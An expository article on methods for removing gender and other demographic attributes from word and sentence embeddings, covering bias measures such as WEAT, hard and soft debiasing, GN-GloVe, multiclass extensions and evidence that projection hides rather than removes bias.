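# Removing gender and other demographic attributes from word and sentence representations: methods and limits

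## Word vectors, sentence vectors and the attributes they carry

Attribute removal methods change the numbers that language software uses to represent words and texts, so that a chosen property of people, usually gender, age or race, no longer shows in them. Search engines, translation systems and programs that sort job applications all use such numbers. The numbers come from large collections of human writing, so they contain the meanings of words but also the stereotypes in that writing and traces of whoever wrote it. The first methods for removing gender from word vectors date from 2016. Later methods use quite different mathematics, and their inventors do not all define "removed" the same way.

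### From words to vectors

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. The linguist John Rupert Firth described the underlying idea in 1957, when he argued that we can learn what a word is like from the words that occur near it. A typical program starts with an arbitrary vector for each word, then goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the vectors until they predict which words occur near which others. "Nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors end up close together, even though the program is given no definitions.

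Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used word vectors from GloVe, a widely used embedding method. GloVe's developers had trained these vectors on about 840 billion words of web text. The set covers 2.2 million distinct words, each represented by 300 numbers. A single number seldom means anything by itself; the distances and directions between vectors carry the meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Because of this regularity, researchers can speak of a gender direction, a line along which male and female words differ most.

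Two pieces of arithmetic recur throughout the subject. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results: for (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. Longer vectors give larger dot products, so researchers usually divide by both lengths to get the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Both vectors in the example have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If one vector has length 1, the dot product is how far the other extends in that vector's direction.

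An encoder is the part of a model that turns a sentence or document into one vector. The simplest kind averages the vectors of the words in the text, as *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) did for online biographies. This works better than one might expect, even though it ignores word order and so gives "the nurse thanked the surgeon" and "the surgeon thanked the nurse" the same vector. Recurrent networks take order into account by processing a text one word at a time and updating an internal state after each word. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used the final state as the vector for a tweet. Language models such as BERT also give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a high street.

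The vector then goes to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses a category by whether the total is above or below zero. This divides the space in two with a flat boundary. A nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network with a hidden layer, can draw a boundary of almost any shape. Suppose that each text's vector has only two numbers, which are both positive or both negative for women's texts, and one of each for men's. No straight line separates the two groups, but a classifier that multiplies the two numbers and checks the sign of the product makes no mistakes. An attribute that no linear classifier can recover from an embedding may therefore still be recoverable by a nonlinear one.

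### Two things called bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for two different properties of embeddings. One is a stereotyped association between words, such as "nurse" lying nearer to "she" than to "he". The other is that a fact about a person can be recovered from the embedding, such as the sex of a tweet's author or a biography's subject.

The standard measure of word associations is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in the work above (the journal *Science* published it in 2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair up concepts. WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, say male and female first names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, say career words and family words. For each target word w one computes

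s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

so that a positive score means that the word leans towards careers. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y. To judge whether chance could produce such a difference, one splits the pooled names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference comes out larger. Eight male and eight female names allow 12,870 splits. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, and by construction it cannot exceed 2. For names, careers and family, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81, with a p-value below 0.001. An online study of 38,797 people had found 0.72 for the same pairing, but the two figures are not comparable, since the "subjects" of WEAT are words. There is also reason to distrust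 the size of WEAT scores in general: *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) points to a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

Some of these associations are accurate. Caliskan and colleagues used a variant of the test to score 50 occupation words by their association with female terms, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in 2015 US labour statistics. Removing the association also removes this information, and whether that is a loss depends on what the embedding is used for.

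A text can reveal facts about a person without stating them. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from biographies, then trained classifiers to predict the subject's gender from the remaining text. They balanced the sample by gender and occupation, so that random guessing would score 50% and knowing the occupation would not help. A recurrent network got 68.2% right, and a linear classifier based only on which words occurred got 65.5%. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" were the most predictive. Many other words correlate weakly with gender, and there are too many to delete.

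The two kinds of bias can occur separately. The vector for "nurse" can carry a gender stereotype, but it describes no particular person, so no one's sex can be recovered from it. An author's age may be recoverable from a text vector because of slang and spelling, without any stereotype being involved. Evidence that a method removes one kind of bias is therefore not evidence that it removes the other.

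### Why remove an attribute

The most common reason to remove an attribute is fairness. Elazar and Goldberg start from credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring, where decisions are not supposed to depend on certain properties of the person, which they call protected attributes. Leaving these attributes out of the input is not enough, because other features predict them, and free text predicts them especially well. Elazar and Goldberg instead try to remove the attribute from the embedding. If a classifier's only input is a vector that carries no information about gender, its decision cannot depend on gender.

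Protection against linear classifiers alone does little for privacy, because someone trying to infer a writer's attributes can use any classifier. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs without users' names, but the searches themselves were enough to identify many of the users. *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) cites this case before describing a less obvious one, in which a phone sends an embedding to a remote server instead of the text. Anyone who obtains the embedding may be able to infer things about the writer. *You Are What You Write* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2022) describes a hypothetical insurer that infers from people's writing what the law forbids it to ask them. Researchers test for this danger by training a new classifier on the finished embeddings, and they call it leakage if the classifier predicts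 the attribute better than chance.

Researchers also remove attributes to find out what a model relies on. Removing gender from an embedding and checking whether the predictions change is a more direct test than training a classifier to recover gender, because a model can encode gender without using it for its task. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test on the text itself, removing first names from biographies and swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she" while leaving everything else unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies when the classifier used a list of the words present, for 4.6% with a recurrent network, and for 12.2% with averaged word vectors. If the removal method damages other information along with gender, a changed prediction is only weak evidence that the model relied on gender.

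### Two measures of a fair decision

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give a label to the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = y | woman) = P(Ŷ = y | man)

where Ŷ is the predicted label. The true positive rate is the share of people who really belong in a category whom the classifier puts there, and the gap in true positive rates is the difference between the groups on this figure.

Suppose a set of 200 biographies covers 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are surgeons. A classifier labels 40 men and 12 women as surgeons, all correctly. This violates demographic parity, because 40% of the men but only 12% of the women receive the label. The true positive rate is 40/50, or 80%, for men and 12/20, or 60%, for women, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the classifier found 16 of the female surgeons instead of 12, both true positive rates would be 80%, but it would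 still label 40% of the men and 16% of the women as surgeons. Even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity, since it would label 50 men and 20 women. Demographic parity and equal true positive rates reflect different ideas of fairness, and when groups differ in how often they hold a job, a classifier usually can't satisfy both without losing accuracy.

Real gaps can be as large as the invented one. In the data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, a classifier working from the list of words correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly. A recruiter who used it to list candidates would worsen the existing imbalance.

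### Four datasets and what their labels miss

Most experiments on removing demographic attributes from text representations need each text to have a task label and a protected attribute label. Few public datasets have both, and four of these are used repeatedly.

**Bias in Bios** contains 397,340 English biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from web pages. They cover 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography without its first sentence, which names the job. The gender labels come from the pronouns and are therefore binary, which De-Arteaga and colleagues concede "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions".

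**Trustpilot** consists of consumer reviews, each with a rating from one to five, that Dirk Hovy and colleagues gathered from a review website in 2015. Users could state their gender, birth year and place of residence. Plant and colleagues report that the collectors filled in some of the missing genders from first names, so part of the "sex" label is inferred from names. Location in practice means country. For age, Li and colleagues compare reviewers under 35 with reviewers over 45 and leave out everyone between to avoid errors at a blurred boundary. *SocioProbe* (2022) does the same. This makes the two groups easier to tell apart than young and old people in general. Plant and colleagues keep the middle group, but sort people by their age in 2021, about six years after the reviews were collected.

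**PAN16** comes from a 2016 competition in guessing the age and gender of authors. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) reports that the English training set covers 428 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each (Elazar and Goldberg give the number of users as 436). Annotators found the users through their LinkedIn profiles and judged gender from name and photograph, dropping unclear cases. Where a profile gave no birth date, they estimated age from the year the person began a degree, which underestimates the age of anyone who started university late. Elazar and Goldberg reduced the five age bands to two, 18–34 and 35 and over. With so few authors, a classifier may learn individual habits instead of those of an age group, unless each author's tweets are all in either the training set or the test set.

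**DIAL** has the most indirect labels of the four. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, took 59.2 million geolocated tweets that American users sent in 2013 and looked up the racial make-up of each sender's census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. A statistical model then combined the location with the words of the tweets to estimate how far each tweet resembled African-American English. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics, and they stress that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American. Elazar and Goldberg nevertheless use the dialect as a stand-in for race, and keep only tweets for which the model was more than 80% confident. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, in which the wording is very predictive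 of the label. This is expected, because the label comes partly from the wording. A Black author who writes standard English may well be labelled white in these data, so a method that succeeds on DIAL has hidden dialect but not necessarily race.

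## Gender as a direction: removal by projection

If gender corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, one can remove it by subtracting each vector's component along that direction. Ben Schmidt proposed this in a 2015 blog post, removing one dimension for each gendered word pair. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, independently developed a more selective procedure, which much later work either extends or disputes. They wanted to remove the female association from "receptionist" but keep it in "queen", and otherwise change the vectors as little as possible.

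They worked mainly with 300-dimensional vectors that Google had trained on news articles with word2vec, another widely used embedding method. They kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two word vectors equals their cosine similarity.

### Finding the direction

Subtracting "he" from "she" gives one candidate for the gender direction. A single pair is a shaky basis, however, because words have other uses: "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs. Three consist of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself, her–his), two of relatives (mother–father, daughter–son) and one of first names (Mary–John); the other four are female–male, girl–boy, woman–man and gal–guy. They combined the ten differences by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors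 varies most. Here that is the vector g of length 1 that makes

(g · (x₁ − y₁))² + … + (g · (x₁₀ − y₁₀))²

as large as possible, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the female and male words of pair i. This one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any other. One can also keep several components and treat gender as a subspace; the later steps work the same way.

To check whether such a direction reflects human stereotypes, they placed occupation words along the simple she–he line. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" fell at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. These positions correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. GloVe vectors trained on web pages put the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is not peculiar to news text or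 word2vec.

### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias is the association of neutral words with explicitly gendered ones. For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, it is the average overlap with the gender direction:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how strictly bias is measured. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean, and with c = 0, any lean counts in full. For 327 occupation words and c = 1, Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained 0.08. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the average lean is small but larger than chance would produce.

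Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that comes from gender. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because the first two both lean female. To measure this, one splits each vector into a part along the gender direction, w_g = (w · g)g, and a remainder, w⊥ = w − w_g. The share of a similarity that is due to gender is then

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

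The subtracted term is the similarity that the two words would have without the gender direction. For "receptionist" and "softball", β is 67%; for "pitcher" and "softball", whose connection has nothing to do with gender, it is −1%. Gender accounts for 31% of the similarity between "businessman" and "football", but only 2% of that between "footballer" and "football". Because β measures only gender that lies along g, it does not capture similarity that comes from a stereotype encoded elsewhere in the two vectors.

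### Neutralise, equalise, soften

The main method, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first, neutralising, subtracts from every neutral word its component along the gender direction and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

Take a space of three dimensions in which she = (−1, 0, 0) and he = (1, 0, 0), so that gender is the first coordinate. Let nurse = (−0.6, −0.8, 0) and captain = (0.6, 0.8, 0). All four vectors have length 1. "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.6 to "she" and −0.6 to "he", and for "captain" it is the other way round. Neutralising gives

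nurse: (−0.6, −0.8, 0) → (0, −0.8, 0) → (0, −1, 0)

captain: (0.6, 0.8, 0) → (0, 0.8, 0) → (0, 1, 0)

Both occupations now have a similarity of 0 to both pronouns and are √2, or about 1.41, from each. Before, "nurse" was 0.89 from "she" and 1.79 from "he". The direct bias of the two words has fallen from 0.6 to 0. However, the two occupations still point in opposite directions. If other female-stereotyped words also have a negative second coordinate, that coordinate will still identify them as female-stereotyped.

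A third occupation shows the effect on indirect bias. Let receptionist = (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Its similarity to "nurse" is 0.36, all of it from the first coordinate. After neutralising, "receptionist" is (0, 0, 1) and its similarity to "nurse" is 0, so β for the original pair is 100%.

In this toy space "he" and "she" differ in gender and nothing else. Real pairs are less tidy. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by more than the gender direction accounts for, so neutralising "babysit" does not make it equidistant from the two. The second step, equalising, deals with this by changing the gendered words. One averages the two words of a pair and removes the average's gender component, which leaves a vector ν. The two words then go on either side of ν, at equal distances along the gender direction:

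w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Suppose that grandmother = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), grandfather = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and babysit = (0, 1, 0). "Babysit" has a similarity of 0.8 to "grandmother" and 0 to "grandfather". Here ν = (0, 0.4, 0.4), and the equalised words are roughly (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.82, 0.4, 0.4), each with a similarity of 0.4 to "babysit". Equalising must place the two words on opposite sides because real pairs do not always start on opposite sides. In the news vectors, "male" and "female" both lay on the female side, so only rescaling their gender components would have given them the same vector.

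Equalising also erases differences that one may want to keep. For example, a language model should give "grandfather a regulation" a higher probability than "grandmother a regulation", because English speakers only use the first. Equalising may also bring little benefit. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) found that it didn't improve WEAT results compared with simply neutralising every word.

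Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a gentler option, soft debiasing. It applies one linear transformation T to the whole vocabulary and chooses T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender subspace. The first term penalises any change in the similarities between words. The second penalises whatever gender component the neutral words still have. A very large λ reproduces neutralising, and a small one leaves the vectors almost alone. They set λ to 0.2.

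### What the first tests measured

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the result with analogies. They searched for pairs of words x and y whose difference points in nearly the same direction as "she" minus "he", keeping only pairs at most a distance of 1 apart so that the two words were related in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. A majority rated 29 pairs (19%) as stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 72 as appropriate, such as queen–king. After hard debiasing, the stereotyped share fell to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

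Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. RG and WS compare word-vector similarities with human ratings, and MSR is a set of analogy puzzles. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Test | Original vectors | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| MSR | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

This is good evidence that the method does little general damage, as expected when it removes only one of 300 dimensions. The fall in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it follows from the arithmetic. After equalising, "she" minus "he" lies exactly along the gender direction. Neutral words have no component in that direction, so the difference between any two of them is perpendicular to it and scores zero. Sewing–carpentry therefore cannot appear on the new list, whatever other gender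 associations the two words retain. Each of the nine stereotyped pairs that did appear contains a word the method does not neutralise, such as "hostess", "ballerina" or "maid".

Analogies also exaggerate the original problem. The usual program completes "man is to doctor as woman is to …" by computing doctor − man + woman and returning the nearest word, excluding the three words in the question. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed this exclusion. The answer became "doctor", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" gave "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". Uncontroversial analogies depend on the exclusion too. Without it, accuracy on a standard test set fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because "man is to king as woman is to …" now gave "king".

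The reason is that "man" and "woman" have very similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 according to Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. Subtracting one and adding the other changes the third word's vector very little, so the program tends to return a close neighbour of that word, whether or not gender connects the two. For example, it completes "Man is to apple as woman is to …" with "apples". "Homemaker" and "computer programmer" have a similarity of 0.50, which is high for two words with no obvious connection, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the famous "homemaker" answer to this similarity rather than to gender.

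The pair-generating program of Bolukbasi and colleagues works differently, but it too can only return two different words, and its results depend on its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to …", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings. Lowering the distance limit from 1 to 0.9 gave "nurse", and lowering it to 0.8 gave "doctors". The original vocabulary was drawn from the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", in place 51,839; with 100,000 words it became the answer. Nissim and colleagues do not doubt that embeddings contain stereotypes, and neither the occupation ratings nor WEAT depends on analogies. But because the program compiled its list by looking for gender differences, the 29 pairs out of 150 do not mean that a fifth of an embedding's associations are sexist.

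### One direction or several

The method assumes that gendered pairs differ in roughly the same direction, so that grandmother − grandfather is similar to gal − guy. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not parallel in practice, partly because words have several meanings and partly because each pair carries its own stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between two differences across the ten pairs was 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This is high for vectors in 300 dimensions, since differences between randomly chosen words averaged 0. But a word can still lean female by one pair and male by another.

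Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions against each of the ten pairs, and only about a quarter leaned the same way on all ten. "Surgeon" leaned male on she–he but female on woman–man, and its plural, "surgeons", leaned female even on she–he. Hard debiasing combines the ten pairs because each is noisy, so these inconsistencies don't invalidate it. But the direction still depends on which ten pairs are chosen, and nobody has a principled way to choose them. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected the word lists that earlier studies had used to define bias and found that researchers often reuse lists made for other purposes, with little guidance on how to choose them. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) reports that Antoniak and Mimno examined 178 gendered pairs and found that the choice could greatly change the measured bias.

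Gender may not be confined to a linear subspace, so Vargas and Cotterell tested a nonlinear version of the method, which first maps the word vectors into a higher-dimensional space and looks for the main gender components there. None of the several mappings they tried did notably better than the linear method on WEAT, on the neighbours of occupation words, or in stopping a classifier from telling male-leaning words from female-leaning ones. They conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, but allow that some other nonlinear method might do better. Both versions left much of the gender information in place, so their similar results don't show that a linear subspace captures all of it.

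The method also treats gender as a line between male and female, which leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and found that most treat gender as binary and study English or a few other well-resourced languages. In languages such as Spanish and German, nouns for objects also have a grammatical gender, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says it is unclear whether projection would work in such languages.

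### Which words to leave alone

Hard debiasing needs a list of words that are gendered by definition, so that it doesn't remove gender from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "brother", and kept 218 of the results after checking them by hand. They treated doubtful words as neutral. To cover the full Google vocabulary of 3 million words, they trained a linear classifier on this list, which brought the total to 6,449. They concede that the choice of words is subjective and should suit the application.

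In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) applied the extended list to vectors trained on Wikipedia and checked which strongly gendered analogies survived. Only 16.5% of the appropriate ones did, against 80.0% of the stereotyped ones, the opposite of the intended result. The list exempted terms such as "wolf cub" and "au lait" from neutralisation. They then replaced it with an automatic rule. They computed one direction from pairs like man–woman and another from stereotyped pairs like doctor–midwife, and neutralised a word only if it aligned more strongly with the second. With the same projection, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones survived. The original crowd test had found appropriate analogies largely intact, but it used different vectors and let the program generate new analogies after debiasing,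 so it could not show which of the old ones had been lost.

Some words belong on neither list. The 218 words include "womb" and "menopause" but not "pregnant", and *OSCaR* (2020) gives the weakened link between "pregnant" and "female" as an example of projection going too far. Its own method changes the angle between the gender subspace and, say, an occupation subspace until the two are at right angles, instead of deleting either. A simpler compromise is to subtract only part of the gender component:

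w′ = w − θ w_g, with θ between 0 and 1

In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, Sugino and Itoh (2025) show users how much debiasing changes the meanings of Japanese words, then let them set θ separately for each category of words. They argue that no fixed definition of gender bias will suit everyone.

### When projection matches an unbiased corpus

Hard debiasing began as a geometric intuition, with no proof that it does what one would ideally do, which is to train on text without the bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues supplied a proof for a special case. Methods such as GloVe and the common form of word2vec in effect compress a large table M, whose entry M(w, x) records how strongly the words w and x go together in the training text. Each word gets a word vector and a context vector, and dot products between the two kinds reproduce the table's entries.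 Now call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if M(w, x) = M(w, y). Suppose that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and that the context vectors are the word vectors multiplied by a constant λ. Then

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ w · (x − y)

Projection removes the component of w along x − y, so the right-hand side becomes zero. A table rebuilt from the new vectors would be that of a text in which w is equally associated with x and y.

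The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The vectors must reproduce the table exactly, which real vectors do not. The projection must remove every direction that the pair differences span, up to ten for ten pairs, and not just the first principal component. The vectors must also not be scaled to length 1 beforehand, because their lengths carry information. The 2016 procedure breaks the last two conditions. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs, so a word made neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman".

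Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same analysis to examine how much of the bias comes from the text and how much from the embedding method. On average, 200 randomly chosen words were no more gendered in their Wikipedia vectors (0.119) than in the text (0.125). For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and the female association of "nurse" grew more than fivefold. They attribute this to embeddings placing words close together when they appear in similar contexts, even if the words seldom occur side by side.

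It also exposed two faults in WEAT. First, cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, and more frequent words have longer vectors, so a word that is unbiased between x and y can still get a non-zero score if x is more common than y. Second, when each set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the actual difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues could make "door" significantly more male than "curtain" by using "masculine" and "feminine" as the gender words, and significantly more female by using "man" and "woman". Larger sets make such results harder to contrive, but a lower WEAT score after debiasing does not prove that the bias has gone.

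### Confining gender to one coordinate

Instead of repairing finished vectors, one can train them so that gender has a place of its own. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, did this with a variant of GloVe called GN-GloVe. Each vector has two parts: a last coordinate reserved for gender, and all the others, which should be free of it. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

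J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the counts of words occurring together. J_D pushes apart, on the last coordinate, words that are male and female by definition. On the other coordinates, J_E penalises each neutral word vector w by (v · w)², where v is the average difference between male and female words. The training program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data. Users can drop the last coordinate to get gender-free vectors, or keep it if they need the information, as a medical researcher might.

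A penalty reduces the gender component of a word without forcing it to zero. The average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues tested which of four word pairs best matched he–she, where one pair was gendered by definition (waiter–waitress), one was a stereotype (doctor–nurse) and two were unrelated. The definitional pair was the best match 97.7% of the time in GN-GloVe, 84.1% in hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% in ordinary GloVe. However, training had used 20 of the 22 definitional pairs. On the 40 questions with the other two pairs, the figures were 75%, 25% and 57.5%, in the same order. Hard debiasing did worse on these questions than no debiasing, perhaps because it had neutralised gendered words missing from its list,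 but two pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

According to Zhao and colleagues, one advantage of GN-GloVe is that it needs no separate classifier to find the neutral words. It still needs lists of male, female and neutral words, which they took from dictionary definitions. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) objects that GN-GloVe cannot repair an existing embedding because it learns its vectors from scratch.

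### More than two groups

Race and religion have no single pair of opposites. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, 2019) replaced the pairs with larger sets containing one word for each group, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" for religion. They subtracted each set's average from its members, pooled the results and kept the first k principal components as the bias subspace. Three words minus their average can spread over two dimensions, so one direction is generally not enough. Hard and soft debiasing then work as before. The sign of a word's projection onto the gender direction shows which way the word leans, but with several groups one can measure only how much of a word lies in the subspace, not which group it leans towards.

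Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. They measured bias by the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between words for the groups and words for stereotypes about them, where 1 means no association. Hard debiasing raised this distance from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. Soft debiasing raised it more for race (to 0.985) and less for religion (to 0.894). Debiasing slightly improved performance on two standard language tasks, recognising names and grouping words into phrases, but usually made it slightly worse on a third, labelling parts of speech.

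The measure has a weakness because it averages over all the groups. If every group moved away from a word like "violent" by the same amount, the score would rise even though the differences between the groups, which make a stereotype, stayed the same.

The analogies that Manzini and colleagues offered as evidence of the original bias are even weaker. Nissim and colleagues found, and Manzini and colleagues confirmed, that the queries in the first version of the paper were backwards, so the analogy in its title was really "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Later versions corrected the queries and changed the examples. Nissim and colleagues then tried to reproduce the final set. For "christian is to familial as muslim is to …", the reported answer, "warzone", had an average rank of 7,172 among the candidates.

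## What remains after the gender direction is removed

Hard debiasing sets every neutral word's component along the gender direction to zero, so a test that looks only along that direction finds nothing afterwards. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked at the similarities between neutral words instead. They concluded that hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, which confines gender to one coordinate, mostly hide gender bias without removing it. Their argument runs as follows:

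1. A word's position along the gender direction measures its gender association but does not determine it. The association also shows in the word's neighbours: "nurse" lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".
2. Removing the gender direction leaves most pairs of neutral words about as similar as they were.
3. Before debiasing, words with the same stereotype lay close together.
4. They therefore still lie close together, and a program can tell from the vectors alone which words used to lean female and which male.

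Removing the gender direction barely changes the similarity between a typical pair of occupation words. The similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the product of their gender components plus the dot product of their remaining components, and projection removes only the first term. Occupation words in the Google News vectors have an average gender component of 0.08, so for a typical pair the removed term is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 then increases the remaining similarity by less than 1%.

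Two more words in the toy space of the previous section show the consequence. There the first coordinate was gender, and neutralising turned "nurse" into (0, −1, 0) and "captain" into (0, 1, 0). Now let pilot = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), and give "receptionist" a new vector, (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48), with a negative second coordinate like that of "nurse". Neutralising these two gives

receptionist: (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) → (0, −0.8, 0.6)

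pilot: (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) → (0, 0.8, 0.6)

All four words now have a direct bias of 0, but "nurse" and "receptionist" still have a similarity of 0.8, compared with 0.872 before, and so do "captain" and "pilot". Sorting the words by the sign of their second coordinate recovers every word's original gender leaning. The 2016 measure of indirect bias, β, barely reflects this, since it attributes only 8% of the original similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" to gender.

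Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They named indirect bias, listed reducing it among their aims, and gave an example of progress. Before debiasing, the five occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. The list improved, but it still included "bookkeeper", one of the most female-leaning occupations in the original vectors. They did not measure the effect across the vocabulary because, they explained, nobody knows how much of such similarity is actually due to gender. In a footnote, Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this discussion but object that it treats indirect bias mostly as a nuance.

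### Tests on the neutralised words

Gonen and Goldberg tested the vectors published with the two methods. They excluded the words each method treats as gendered by definition, leaving 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They measured each word's original lean by its projection on he − she before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, they took this projection from ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

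The clustering test used the 500 words that leaned most male and the 500 that leaned most female before the removal. K-means, which divides vectors into compact groups without using labels, split these words into two groups. If gender played no part in the grouping, the two groups would match the old leanings for about 50% of the words.

In a second test, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, then correlated this count with the word's own original lean. They ran the test on the whole vocabulary and again on a list of professions. Finally, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words, half of them male-leaning, and used it to predict the original leanings of the other 4,000.

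| Test | Original word2vec | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

GN-GloVe does better than hard debiasing on clustering and worse on everything else. K-means finds the most prominent split, while a classifier learns from labelled examples and can detect a fainter difference. A drop in clustering accuracy may therefore mean only that some other difference between the words has become more prominent than gender.

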